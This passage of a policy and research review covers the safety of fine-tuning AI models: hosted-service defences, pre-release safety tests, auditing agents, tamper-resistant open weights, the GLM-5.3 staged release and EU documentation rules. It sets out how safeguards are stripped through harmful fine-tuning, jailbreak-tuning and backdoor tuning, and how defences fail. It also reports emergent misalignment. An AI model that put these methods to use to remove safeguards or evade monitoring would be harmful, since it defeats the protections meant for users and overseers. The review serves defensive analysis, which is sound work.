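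The team left out answers that looked like refusals, which had made models less coherent, and took the best of the rest until they equalled 5% of the customer's data. For a customer with 5,400 examples, that means 270 more. Training then minimises the ordinary loss over the combined set:

L(θ) = L_CE(θ; D_customer ∪ D_safe).

To imitate a provider that doesn't know what customers will upload, the team never used the dataset under test to build the misaligned models.

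| Result | No defence | Divergence penalty | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, average over four flawed datasets | 18.8% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Incoherent answers to the same questions | 18.1% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Accuracy on algebra with swapped operators | 30% to 38% | 0% to 1% | 33% to 38% |
| Accuracy on questions in Faroese | 41.6% | 44.6% | 40.3% |

Both methods removed over 90% of the misalignment. The penalty also kept answers coherent, but it stopped the model from learning algebra in which, for example, a plus sign no longer meant addition. This happened because the penalty applies to every departure from the original model, useful or harmful. The Faroese result suggests that the penalty may not hinder more realistic tasks, even in a language the model hardly knew.

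In reinforcement fine-tuning on school maths, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defence, to 87.7% with the penalty, and to 91.3% with 5% of randomly chosen helpful examples added. A third defence, which uses an internal pattern associated with an "evil" persona, cut misalignment by 97% in the main tests. At the same strength, it reduced maths accuracy to 38.3%, well below the untrained model's 66.3%. A host that offers both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning may therefore need different defences for each.

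These methods need little extra computing. Kaczér and colleagues describe the amount the penalty adds as negligible. The selected examples add training in proportion to their number, and the candidates have to be scored once.

These results are promising, but they come from small models and mostly single training runs, and they concern emergent misalignment, not the loss of refusals. The selected examples also didn't stop the model from learning the specific fault in its training data. After training on bad medical advice, the protected model still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, about the same as the unprotected one. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because the customer's data still has its intended effect, but it would be a serious failure for a clinic whose data contained mistakes.

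Other methods change which weights a customer can train, or strengthen the model beforehand. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes GuardSpace, which directs training towards the components of the weights that matter least for safety. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) presents VaccineBooster, which strengthens the model before any customer trains it. VaccineBooster needs no access to customers' data, so it avoids the loss of privacy that screening involves.

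### Testing the model before activation

After training, the newspaper can't use its model until the model passes a safety test. OpenAI tests for 13 kinds of harm, including threats, advice on illicit acts and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in any category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and applies thresholds that customers can't change, even if they have permission to change the filters on a finished model. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run that fails the test.

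A model can also fail to pass the test for reasons unrelated to safety. One OpenAI customer retrained on data that had passed before, with the same seed and settings, and this time the model failed (*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*). A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In February 2026, several customers lost finished jobs because the test kept breaking down. In May, another customer reported the same fault in three jobs on two models (*refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*). Blocking a model that couldn't be tested is cautious, but it leaves customers without the model they spent time training.

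Some blocks that look like mistakes may be correct. *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs* describes a customer whose supervised fine-tuning job passed, but whose preference training job was blocked after using the same 1,000 answers plus 1,000 rejected ones. The customer saw no problem in the data, but the second job taught the model something different from the first.

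A fixed list of questions can miss what a particular customer has trained into a model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigate each fine-tuning job. It could read the training data, query the original and tuned models, and adapt a set of 330 harmful requests to what it found, and it then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They audited eight malicious jobs and five harmless ones 20 times each. With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the malicious cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reading the data alone caught 23.1%, and running the standard requests alone caught 19.4%.

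This is much better than standard tests, but not good enough to block jobs automatically. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 jobs are malicious. The auditor would catch about six of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so only around one alarm in 20 would be right. Someone would have to review the flagged jobs, which means reading customers' data.

The 1% rate is uncertain because it represents one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. With no false alarms allowed, the same auditor caught only 6.2% of malicious cases. However, Egler and colleagues point out that some alarms about harmless jobs reflected real weaknesses that training had introduced by accident. A well-meaning customer would want to know about those.

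### Filters and monitoring in use

Once the newspaper's model is running, the provider can use filters to check prompts and answers. The filters are separate from the model, so fine-tuning doesn't weaken them. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes filters for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and other risks, which block both prompts and answers above a set severity. Such filters could be a nuisance for the newspaper, since they might block the comments the model is supposed to sort.

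Microsoft therefore lets customers configure its filters, and AWS lets Nova Forge customers adjust safety and moderation settings to suit their business. This makes legitimate work possible, but a host's filters then protect people only as far as the customer's settings allow.

Monitoring can be more selective. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes identifiers that let the company trace requests to individual end users of a customer's product. If the company suspects abuse, it can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and in clearer cases it can block that user without shutting down the whole product. Monitoring slows answers, and it reduces privacy because the provider can examine what the newspaper's readers write.

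### Is hosted fine-tuning as risky as open weights?

Henderson and colleagues argued in January 2024 that closed models with hosted fine-tuning were "much closer to open-access models in risk profile" than people assumed. Their evidence was that a customer could remove safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as easily and cheaply as from Meta's downloadable Llama-2. If they are right, rules that treat open and closed models very differently would make little sense.

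Later evidence supports the brief's claim that safeguards are easy to remove. In 2025, Egler and colleagues trained eight malicious models through OpenAI's own service, and all eight got past its existing defences. A determined customer could still defeat a hosted model's safety training almost two years after the brief.

A provider still has control of a hosted model after a customer strips its safeguards. It holds the changed weights, sees the requests and can withdraw the model, and the customer has no copy to keep or publish. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it reserves the right to act faster for safety reasons.

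The value of being able to cut off a customer's access depends on whether the provider notices the misuse. If monitoring has a chance *q* of detecting misuse on any given day, the misuse lasts 1/*q* days on average. A hypothetical 5% chance would give 20 days. Losing the model after 20 days is a real setback for a fraud operation that needs thousands of messages a week. It may come too late to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer, in which case only a filter that blocks the answer would help. If *q* is close to zero, hosting offers little more protection than open weights.

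A provider's control makes a given model safer to offer for fine-tuning, but a hosted model isn't always safer than an open one, because the risk also depends on the model's capability. A hosted model that is more dangerous than anything available for download could do more harm in 20 days than a weaker open model could in a year.

Hosting has a clearer advantage with customers who mean no harm. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model for a school app and unknowingly removes the model's safety measures. A host can add safety examples to the company's training data by default and test the model before children use it. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that even a little training without the divergence penalty can bring misalignment back. A host can apply the penalty to every job, but nobody can enforce its use on downloaded copies.

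The brief therefore overstates how similar the overall risks are, although it does acknowledge that closed models might allow better safeguards in future, possibly only if companies can inspect all their customers' data. A hospital like Aarau still has to give up the privacy of training on its own machines to benefit from a host's checks.

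## Can a downloadable model be made hard to retrain?

Developers can make a downloadable model somewhat harder to retrain for harmful purposes, but nobody has yet built one that withstands a determined attacker and stays as useful as an ordinary model. A provider that publishes weights gives up the screening, testing and monitoring that a host can do, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights or in the equipment that holds them. *Tamper resistance* is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights.

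Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make harmful retraining require far more money, skill or data, while harmless fine-tuning requires no more than it does now. A model that resisted both kinds of training equally would be of little use to a hospital like Aarau, which wants to train it on discharge notes.

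### Why the two goals conflict

Harmful and harmless fine-tuning use the same procedure, so a defence that only slows training affects both. Suppose a provider released a model that hardly changed during the first 500 steps of any training. The Aarau hospital trained one of its models on 1,920 notes. At 16 notes per step and three passes through the notes, training would take 360 steps, and the hospital would end up with almost the same model it started with.

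A defence therefore has to depend on what the training data contains. This is feasible when the legitimate and harmful subjects are far apart, as back pain and nerve gas are. It is much harder for a poisons helpline or a vaccine laboratory, whose legitimate data may cover the same subjects as an attacker's. Casper and colleagues raise the same problem for computer security, where the skills for attacking a system overlap with those for defending it.

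Casper and colleagues note that when a defence does survive repeated fine-tuning, the model tends to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency. Some methods come close to reducing the danger simply by making the model worse at everything.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues published a method called TAR in 2024, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified notation, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

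L(θ) = λ_harm · E_{a∼A}[L_harm(a(θ))] + λ_keep · L_keep(θ).

*a* is an attack from the set A of simulated attacks, and a(θ) is the model's weights after that attack. L_harm measures the harm remaining after the attack, and E averages it over the attacks in A. L_keep measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost before anyone attacks it. The two λ coefficients set how much each part counts, so raising λ_harm makes the model more resistant and usually less capable.

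TAR might give more lasting protection than ordinary safety training because it measures harm in the weights an attacker would end up with by retraining the model. Ordinary safety training reduces harm only in the weights that the provider releases.

The formula averages over the attacks in A, but a real attacker can try many attacks, including some outside A, and keep whichever works best. Casper and colleagues observe that methods of this kind have each trained against only a narrow class of attacks. L_keep covers only what the model can already do, and neither term rewards the model for remaining able to learn a harmless new task, which is what an acquirer wants from fine-tuning.

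Developers of such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred steps, about as many as the hypothetical Aarau job would take.

In a related approach called *unlearning*, the developer trains a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning hides the knowledge instead of removing it. In one study, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

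### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the defences added after pretraining could withstand. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

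The likely reason is that the model never learned the subject, so an attacker has no knowledge to restore and must teach it from the beginning. That takes suitable text as well as computing power. Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of two thousand books.

Filtering also conflicts less with harmless fine-tuning than TAR does, because it doesn't train the weights to resist change. Aarau could train a filtered model on discharge notes as easily as an unfiltered one. A vaccine laboratory would be worse off, because the model would lack background knowledge the laboratory needs. The filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

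The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues put a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer in the prompt. This is a serious gap because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a search tool. A model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at finding and judging documents on it, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. One unlearning method did stop the model from using supplied information, until someone fine-tuned it.

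Filtering seems to work best for a whole field of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues report that it gave no lasting protection against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, or in some narrower scientific topics. Results also vary within biology, where OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

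The 10,000-step result is the strongest in this field, but it comes from the people who developed the method, several of whom also co-wrote the review with Casper. Other defences had similar reported figures, but outside testers got lower ones. Tse and colleagues still consider filtering one of the most durable defences, and cite two other studies in support.

A newer idea is for the developer to try to confine selected abilities to separate modules during pretraining, then leave those modules out of the public release. The developer would not have to discard the knowledge and could give a vetted laboratory the complete model. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the technique only at small scale.

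### Models meant to fail when someone retrains them

Some researchers have tried to make a model useless to anyone who retrains it for a forbidden purpose. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" and showed that a small language model could remain good at identifying people's professions from text while becoming very hard to adapt to identifying their gender. The experiment involved only one narrow task that the developers had chosen in advance, whereas a general model has countless possible harmful uses.

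Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, applies the idea to chat models by training them to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model to comply, its general ability should collapse, leaving it unable to follow instructions well enough to be dangerous.

SDD still allows harmless fine-tuning. A provider that wanted to block all fine-tuning would need weights that no training could usefully change, and none of the defences tested below comes close to that.

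### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Different teams test their defences with different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had protected against tampering or misuse, including one protected with TAR.

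The team scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. It tried 40 training configurations for each pair of model and attack and kept the one with the highest harm score. It excluded configurations that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. Without that limit, the results would include models that comply with harmful requests but are too damaged to give useful answers. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the team maximised harm alone.

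| Kind of tampering | Harm score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 on average |
| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 0.82 on average |
| Harmful fine-tuning with an adapter | 0.81 on average |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 on average |
| Jailbreak-tuning, changed style | 0.76 on average |
| Multilingual harmful fine-tuning | 0.76 on average |
| Altering internal activity while the model runs | Comparatively small rise in models with 7–8 billion weights |
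| Harmless fine-tuning, of all weights or with an adapter | 0.35 on average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

Jailbreak-tuning combines harmful fine-tuning with prompting tricks that get around refusals. The competing-objectives version was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. But the six harmful kinds of fine-tuning all scored within 0.08 of one another, so a defence that stopped only the worst would achieve little.

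Every model's harm score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack that left its general ability mostly intact. The unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After harmful fine-tuning with an adapter, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

The TAR model resisted attack better than the unprotected Llama, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 0.1. Few acquirers would want such a model, even if it resisted attack well.

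Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about the level of guessing, but their harm scores still averaged at least 0.70 after malicious attacks. With SDD and three other defences, harm scores came within 0.04 of the unprotected model's score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This is a particularly clear failure for SDD because, if it had worked as intended, no attack could have made the model harmful while keeping at least 90% of its general ability.

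The defences were more useful against weak attacks. In one test, the team limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, then adjusted each defence's settings to counter it. A defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Every defended model still scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack.

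The weak attack is closer to the situation of a company with a few harmful examples among thousands of support transcripts. Another defence, CRL, reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not protect against malicious attacks. Tamper resistance may therefore be more useful for preventing accidents by careless acquirers than for stopping determined attackers. The evidence is thin, because Booster's settings were chosen to counter the weak attack and the study did not measure how well the protected models learned a harmless new task.

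The benchmark mainly tested defences that make a model refuse harmful requests. It did not test models that lacked the dangerous knowledge from the start, so its results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

### How much resistance would be enough?

Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. How hard it is to get the training data may matter more, and they consider that an open question.

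An attacker also has to succeed only once. If an attack costs *c*, a defence makes it *k* times as expensive, and *N* people use the resulting model, the cost per user is

*kc* / *N*.

If a defence raises the cost of a $50 attack a hundredfold, to $5,000, and 10,000 people download the altered model, the attack costs 50 cents per download. People already share such models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. To work, a defence would have to make even the first successful attack too expensive or too difficult, because copying the altered model is almost free.

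### Sealed and split delivery

A provider can also let an acquirer run a model without handing over usable weights. It might supply a locked machine with the model installed, much as scanner makers already supply built-in software, or encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them. A hospital could then keep its records on site, and the provider could still prevent retraining.

| Method | How it works | Main obstacle |
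|---|---|---|
| Hardware locking | The model runs only on certified, secure equipment | Smaller developers may not be able to afford the specialised hardware |
| Split deployment | The acquirer runs part of the model, and the provider keeps the rest on its servers | Constant communication slows the model, and attackers may reconstruct the missing part |
| Homomorphic encryption | The weights stay encrypted even while the model computes, and only the provider can prepare inputs for it | Current systems handle only tens of millions of weights |
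| Encrypted weights with keys managed on the chip | An authorised decryption step must take place before anyone can run or change the model | Nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model |

Casper and colleagues don't count the first three methods as open-weight releases, because users can't run the full model independently. They see these methods as possible intermediate steps that would let a developer watch for problems before publishing the weights. They expect hardware locking and homomorphic encryption to suit only niche uses. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part of a small split model, but it is unclear how much harder this is with a large one.

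On-chip encryption is the most interesting method for fine-tuning, because the authorisation step could control changes to the model as well as its use. In principle, Aarau could train a model inside the sealed system, and the provider's safety tests could run there automatically before the new version unlocked. The hospital would keep its notes private and still benefit from checks like those a host would run. But if the provider shipped the same weights to every customer, one successful extraction would end the protection for all of them.

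Companies can also ship separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Anyone with the weights can switch these off, but Tse and colleagues still recommend them because they prevent accidents, deter unskilled attackers and give acquirers something to build on.

### Releasing a model whose safeguards won't last

A provider that can't rely on its safeguards has to ask whether the model would be acceptable without them. In the framework by Concordia AI and Zhipu, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

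| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers hosted access while it evaluates a weight release |
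| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biology or hacking | Suspends or postpones release |

Tse and colleagues judge a model's risk by where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society could absorb the harm. They measure capability in the worst case, after a well-resourced actor has fine-tuned the model. They accept less capability in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because some capabilities may be acceptable only behind a provider's filters.

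A model can change zones without any change to its weights, because the judgement depends partly on society's ability to cope. A model that finds flaws in hospital software might be too dangerous in January and tolerable in June, once hospitals have repaired the flaws. This gives a developer a reason to delay release even if it can't improve the safeguards in the meantime.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four factors together but give no formula for combining them, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to choose the more permissive zone.

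In the yellow zone, vetting and hosted access work only until the weights are public. A staged release that always ends in publication only delays the risk, unless the developer learns something that changes its plans or defenders use the time to prepare.

A developer can learn more from a staged release by letting early users fine-tune the model on its own service. Casper and colleagues note that such a developer typically wouldn't want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still act. A company that planned to keep the model hosted would restrict the data.

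Allowing vetted users to download the weights is riskier than giving them hosted access. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 50 recipients and a 1% chance for each, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 39%. Hosted access would let the same 50 organisations test the model without this risk, but they couldn't examine or change the weights.

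### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company explains in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, compared with 77.2 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

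Both versions share the same base model, so all of this improvement came from training after pretraining. Axios reported that Zhipu had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Filtering the pretraining data alone would not prevent gains like these, since a developer can teach dangerous skills later.

The scores also show how hard it can be to decide how much caution a release needs. Tse and colleagues call for the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, when an open-weight model exceeds the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, but scored more than 20 points below both on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them.

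Selected security partners tested the model first in controlled settings, and wider hosted access followed. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Zhipu added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only that training is part of the weights, and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after downloading it.

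KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the model's weights went online on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, stated that the licence explicitly allows fine-tuning.

A month later, Anthropic published tests of the released model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this conclusion, but the result fits what Hossain and colleagues found in smaller open-weight models. If the safeguards are that weak, many attackers won't need to retrain the model.

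The size of GLM-5.3 may limit retraining more than its safeguards do. It has 753 billion weights, and KIberblick puts the minimum needed to run it at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary computer. The model's page on the download site Hugging Face has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month but only three fine-tuned versions, alongside 37 compressed ones. This supports Tse and colleagues' argument that few people can fine-tune the largest models, although the page doesn't show private versions.

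Zhipu argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few companies with closed models. Axios describes a case that supports this, in which Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because safeguards had stopped American models from helping. Zhipu also reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

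Anthropic had been more restrictive with Mythos Preview, giving it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders had a head start of about five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Zhipu's partners had two weeks before the weights became public, which is little time to find and fix flaws in widely used software.

Withholding a model's weights gains a developer time only until someone else publishes the weights of a comparable model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If other skills follow the same pattern, a hospital would also have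 to wait about four to seven months for a comparable model that it could train on its own machines.

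## What must the provider and the acquirer document?

Before an acquirer trains a model further, it needs information that usually only the provider has. It should know what types of data the provider used in the original training and what the provider left out, such as the hazardous biology data that OpenAI excluded from gpt-oss's training. It should also know how much computation the original training used, because EU regulators compare that amount with the acquirer's own when deciding whether the acquirer counts as a new provider.

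The acquirer also needs the provider's safety test results broken down by category. A hospital worries more about leaks of patient data than about hacking, and an average over both could hide a problem with either. Knowing the model's weaknesses also helps the acquirer decide what to test first.

Acquirers benefit from knowing which fine-tuning methods and settings the provider has tried. Fraser and colleagues list several that may affect safety but that they had not yet explored, including the subject and variety of the data, the learning rate, the system prompt and how much the weights are compressed. A provider that had tested even a few of these could warn acquirers about the harmful ones.

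Finally, the provider should state which changes void its claims, such as further training or a new system prompt. An acquirer who sees only a low rate of compliance with harmful requests could easily assume that the rate still holds after such changes.

### Why the information is hard to find

Large developers disclose little about training. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores them on what they make public, training data was the most opaque area, as in 2023 and 2024. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation their final training runs used.

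Information on safety is more common but often vague. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a *model card*, the page where a developer describes a model, and 376 included safety information. This information often consisted only of general warnings, with no account of how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed. Documentation was no better for the more popular models.

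Chae and colleagues also point out that developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, but rarely disclose this in a standard way. An acquirer then can't tell whether the model learned its refusals from its own developer's safety training or by imitating another company's model.

### What EU law requires of the provider

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep two sets of documentation. One is for regulators, who can ask to see it, and covers training, testing and evaluation results. The other, under Article 53(1)(b), is for companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

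*Annex XII* sets the minimum content of the documentation for these companies. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, architecture and number of weights, the software it works with, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. The provider must also describe the type and origin of its data and how it curated them, but the annex does not require safety test results.

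The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of 2025, lists these requirements as fields to fill in. Each field is marked for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models), for national authorities, or for companies that build on the model. Providers share the information marked for companies without being asked, but share the authorities' information only on request.

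| Information | Who receives it under the form |
|---|---|
| The parent model, if the provider fine-tuned an existing one | Acquirers and authorities |
| Broad type and origin of the training data, and how the provider processed them | Acquirers and authorities |
| Subjects, languages and amount of training data | Authorities only |
| Number of weights | Acquirers get a range, the AI Office the figure |
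| Training computation | Authorities only |
| Training methods and the reasons for the main choices | Authorities only |
| Intended or forbidden uses | Acquirers and authorities |
| Safety test results by category | No field |
| Known weaknesses | No field |
| Fine-tuning settings tested, and changes that void the provider's claims | No field |

A provider could therefore complete the form without telling an acquirer how often the model complies with harmful requests. The acquirer could argue that Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to more, since Annex XII is only a minimum and nobody can understand a model's limitations without test results. That argument would be weaker for an acquirer that only fine-tunes a model and passes it on, because the article refers to companies that build AI systems.

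According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), providers that sign the code must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after putting the model on the market, and give companies up-to-date information within 14 days of a request. The ten-year rule is useful to acquirers who fine-tune, because they may still be running a tuned version long after the provider has moved on to newer models.

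### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to produce either set of documentation. For this exemption to apply, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

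The exemption doesn't cover models with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most advanced models. The EU presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate other models. The largest open-weight models therefore need full documentation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "free and open-source" strictly. A licence may require users to credit the developer or to share copies on the same terms, but any other restriction on use disqualifies the model from the exemption. Meta's Llama licence, which lists forbidden uses, seems to fail this test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

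Oddly, this reading means that a provider that followed Chae and colleagues' advice to include rules on acceptable use in its open-weight licence would lose the exemption and have to write documentation for acquirers.

EU lawmakers justified the exemption partly on the ground that an open release is already transparent, which is only partly true for fine-tuning. Anyone can test published weights, which customers of a closed model can't do, but they can't learn from the weights what tests the provider ran or where it saw the safeguards fail. The exemption removes the duty to document many of the models that acquirers can retrain most freely.

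### Written agreements for high-risk systems

Article 25(4) applies to companies that supply models, tools or other components for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

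*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a company would need such an agreement. The researchers worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to draw up questions that a company would have to answer about a recruitment system built on other companies' models. One is whether its tests can detect bias from data sources further up the supply chain. The researchers warn that a company may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's provider. Their example involved no fine-tuning, which would add questions about how the new training had changed the model.

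These agreements can be hard to arrange. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes an acquirer that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service. It has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model's developer. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain, from the developer to the cloud company to the acquirer. Article 25(4) largely leaves open whether the developer would have to cooperate.

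Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This would protect developers who don't know where their models are used, but a hospital that downloads a model without such a contract would have no right to the developer's help.

The list closest to what an acquirer needs is in Article 25(2), which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended in July 2026. When a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The provider does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(2) covers AI systems, not models supplied on their own.

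### What the acquirer must document

An acquirer that changes a general-purpose model enough becomes the provider of the changed model under EU law. Recital 109 of the AI Act limits its duties to the modification. The acquirer can add information about the change, including any new sources of training data, to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* contains the same limit.

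*Governance-as-Code* (2026) argues that a company using someone else's model can largely rely on the provider's documentation and pass it on, and does not normally have to provide records of the data used to train the original model.

This division works only if the provider has documented the original model. If that model is open-source and exempt, an acquirer that fine-tunes it may have no documentation to add to. Most acquirers also change the model too little to become providers themselves, so Article 53 does not require them to document anything.

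*TechOps* (2025) offers templates that an acquirer could use anyway. In one example, a company fine-tunes a skin-analysis model to give skincare advice. It writes new documentation for the tuned model and for the finished product, and both documents refer to the original model's documentation. Ideally, it also adds its product to the original developer's list of known uses, so the developer would know whom to warn if it later discovered a fault.

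### How well do people document fine-tuned models?

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, where about a third of models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of about two million models, and the median card was 238 words long. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that 66.4% of the site's 3.03 million models had a card by September 2026. The researchers checked only whether the file existed, so some of these cards may be almost empty.

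Model cards for fine-tuned models seldom mention safety. Han and Takahashi (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026) collected fine-tuned versions and adapters of several well-known models. They kept the cards that contained relevant keywords, then used a language model to judge whether each card documented the task, the training method, the data, and any safety aims or measures.

| Original model | Fine-tuned versions | Card documents the data | Card documents safety aims or measures | Card documents all four |
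|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 1 to 2 billion weights | 2,688 | 362 (13%) | 147 (5%) | 65 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 815 (24%) | 324 (10%) | 213 (6%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 57 (43%) | 12 (9%) | 4 (3%) |

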